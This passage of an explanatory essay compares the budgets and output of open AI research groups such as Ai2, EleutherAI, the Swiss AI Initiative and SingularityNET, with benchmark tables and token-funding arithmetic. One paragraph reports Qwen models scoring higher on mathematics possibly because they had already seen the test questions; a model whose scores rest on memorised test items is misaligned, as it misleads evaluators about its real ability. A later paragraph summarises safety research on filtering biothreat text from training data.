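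Ettinger and colleagues tested Apertus alongside Olmo and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3. The table gives percentage scores.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think (32 billion) | Apertus Instruct (70 billion) | Qwen 3 (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 27.9 | 67.3 |

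The first two rows are unfair to Apertus because its makers had not trained it to reason at length. But it also trails on general knowledge, and its science score is close to the 25 per cent that guessing would produce. Its makers had other aims. About 40 per cent of its training data was in more than 1,000 languages other than English, and they left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training. These choices should make Apertus more useful than its scores suggest to a Swiss public office that works in Romansh.

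How far Olmo trails the best models depends on the test. In the week Olmo 3 came out, Google reported about 92 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest part of the science test. Anthropic had reported 59 per cent for a closed model in June 2024, so Olmo was about a year and a half behind on science, but it was much closer in contest mathematics. The companies ran the tests somewhat differently, and their models are probably many times larger. Lambert estimated on an Interconnects podcast that US open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed models by eight to nine months, and that Chinese open-weight models have usually trailed them by four to six.

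### Charitable and commercial budgets

Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 imply costs of about $34.5 billion. That comes to

34.5 billion ÷ 273 days = about $126 million a day

| | Money or computing available | How long Anthropic takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Under $3 million a year | About 34 minutes |
| Ai2's project with NSF and Nvidia | About $30 million a year | Under 6 hours |
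| Swiss AI Initiative | 20 million GPU-hours a year, worth about $40 million | About 8 hours |
| Ai2 as a whole | $145 million in 2024 | About 28 hours |

Anthropic's costs include serving its customers, which these organisations hardly do, so the gap in research spending is smaller than the gap in total costs, but it is still very large. Even MiniMax, a much smaller company than Anthropic, spent about twice as much on research and development in half a year as Ai2 spent on everything in 2024. No plausible increase in donations would let a charity match each of the leading companies' models.

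### The research that smaller sums buy

Researchers can study many questions about how models learn without using a leading model. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, a paper by Yuan He and colleagues, counted how often names appeared in Olmo's training data. They found that a model recognises a fact more easily when the more common name comes first than when the less common one does. They could not have counted the names if the model had been closed or had only its weights released.

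Open data can also expose false results. Several research groups had reported that Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the training rewarded them for random or wrong answers. One explanation was that the models had already seen the test questions, but Alibaba keeps its training data private, so outside researchers could not check directly. Ai2 released a version of Olmo 3 for this kind of check, after removing overlaps between its new training problems and the earlier data. If a training method improves that model, memorised answers are a less likely reason.

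A third kind of research uses many small models. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the proportions of different kinds of training text, trained more than 7,000 models with 30 to 100 million parameters and then tested its predictions on larger ones. The whole project took about 51,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $100,000 at $2 an hour. EleutherAI's Pythia models, from 2023, and Ai2's Olmicro let other groups do similar work without training anything themselves.

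Small budgets can also pay for some safety research. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps of further training on the removed material, far longer than safeguards added after training. The models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. Filtering might also work less well on a much larger model, which might infer what was missing, and a charity can't easily afford to test this.

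### SingularityNET's token and OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017, and it took over much of OpenCog's development. Its foundation created a crypto token, a digital unit that people can trade online. In December 2017 it sold part of the supply for about $36 million, 12 times what Goertzel and Yu had sought for the toddler project. Buyers could spend the tokens on AI services in SingularityNET's online marketplace or try to resell them at a profit. They received no shares and no right to choose the foundation's directors.

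The foundation kept a reserve of tokens. It can pay a programmer in tokens directly or sell some for dollars and pay a normal salary. Its Deep Funding programme also gives tokens to outside developers, with the community voting on many of the proposals. Either way, the budget depends on the token's price. Suppose a foundation holds 100 million tokens and its developers cost $10 million a year:

at $2 a token: 100 million × $2 ÷ $10 million = 20 years of work

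at $0.25 a token: 100 million × $0.25 ÷ $10 million = 2.5 years of work

Both figures are too optimistic, because selling that many tokens would lower the price. Real prices have moved even more than this. SingularityNET's token lost about 99 per cent of its value, falling from above $1 in January 2018 to about one cent in March 2020. A university grant can end early, but it doesn't normally lose nearly all its value while the work continues.

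In 2024 SingularityNET merged its token with those of Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Token holders approved the merger, and from July they could exchange each SingularityNET token for about 0.43 of Fetch.ai's token, FET. The alliance hoped that a single, larger token would attract more investors and pay for more computing. FET had reached about $3.45 in March 2024, but by December 2025 it was below $0.30.

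Ocean's foundation left the alliance in October 2025. Fetch.ai accused it of converting and selling hundreds of millions of tokens meant for the community, which Ocean denied. Fetch.ai and several token holders sued in New York the next month. No one accused SingularityNET of anything, but the merger had meant that a partner's sales could lower the value of its reserve. The whole crypto market also fell that autumn, so Ocean's sales can explain only part of the drop.

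The main software this money supports is OpenCog Hyperon, a rewrite of OpenCog. It has a new programming language, MeTTa, whose programs can inspect and change their own code, and a version of the Atomspace knowledge store that can run across many machines. SingularityNET released an early test version in April 2024 and announced that year that it would spend $53 million on AGI research and computing. In late 2025 the developers were still making the system faster and rebuilding parts of the old OpenCog, such as its methods for reasoning with uncertain knowledge. They do not seem to have published scores on the tests used for language models, so there is no good way to measure how far Hyperon is from the leading systems. The token has still kept this line of research going for years after most funders turned to neural networks.

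Funding a project with a token brings back some of the pressure to keep things scarce. Anyone can run Hyperon for free under its MIT licence without owning a token, so Hyperon's success would not necessarily raise the token's price. The price rises if people need tokens to buy something, or expect that others will. This gives the foundation a reason to spend effort on its paid marketplace and on publicity that the research may not require.

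### Staff, short grants and freedom from sales

All these projects can lose staff to richer employers. Biderman told the Chronicle that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had tripled or quadrupled the pay of people they hired from EleutherAI. Ai2 can pay much more than EleutherAI. Its chief executive earned about $2.1 million in 2024, but it could not offer him Microsoft's computing power. A public mission helps with recruitment. When OpenAI was still a charity, nine of the ten leading researchers it approached accepted, according to the Chronicle, though Google or Microsoft would have paid them much more. But OpenAI could also offer them a place at a well-known new laboratory, which a charity several model generations behind cannot do.

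Short grants make this worse. A researcher who expects a new model to take two years has little reason to stay if the money may run out after one. The five-year NSF and Nvidia project is therefore worth more to Ai2 than the same sum in yearly grants. Several funders whose grants end in different years would give similar protection, but each would want its own reports and might favour different work.

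In return, these organisations can publish the work that a company would most want to hide. Ai2 argues that publishing its failed experiments helps other laboratories avoid repeating them. It gives examples of research built on its models but does not estimate how much work it has saved. The saving would be small if companies had already learned the same lessons in private.

Publication also limits the damage when a funder or a team leaves. Microsoft hired people who knew how to build Olmo, but it could not withdraw Olmo 3's data, code and checkpoints from public use. Another university could continue from them, although it would need about $17 million of computing to repeat an effort of the same size.
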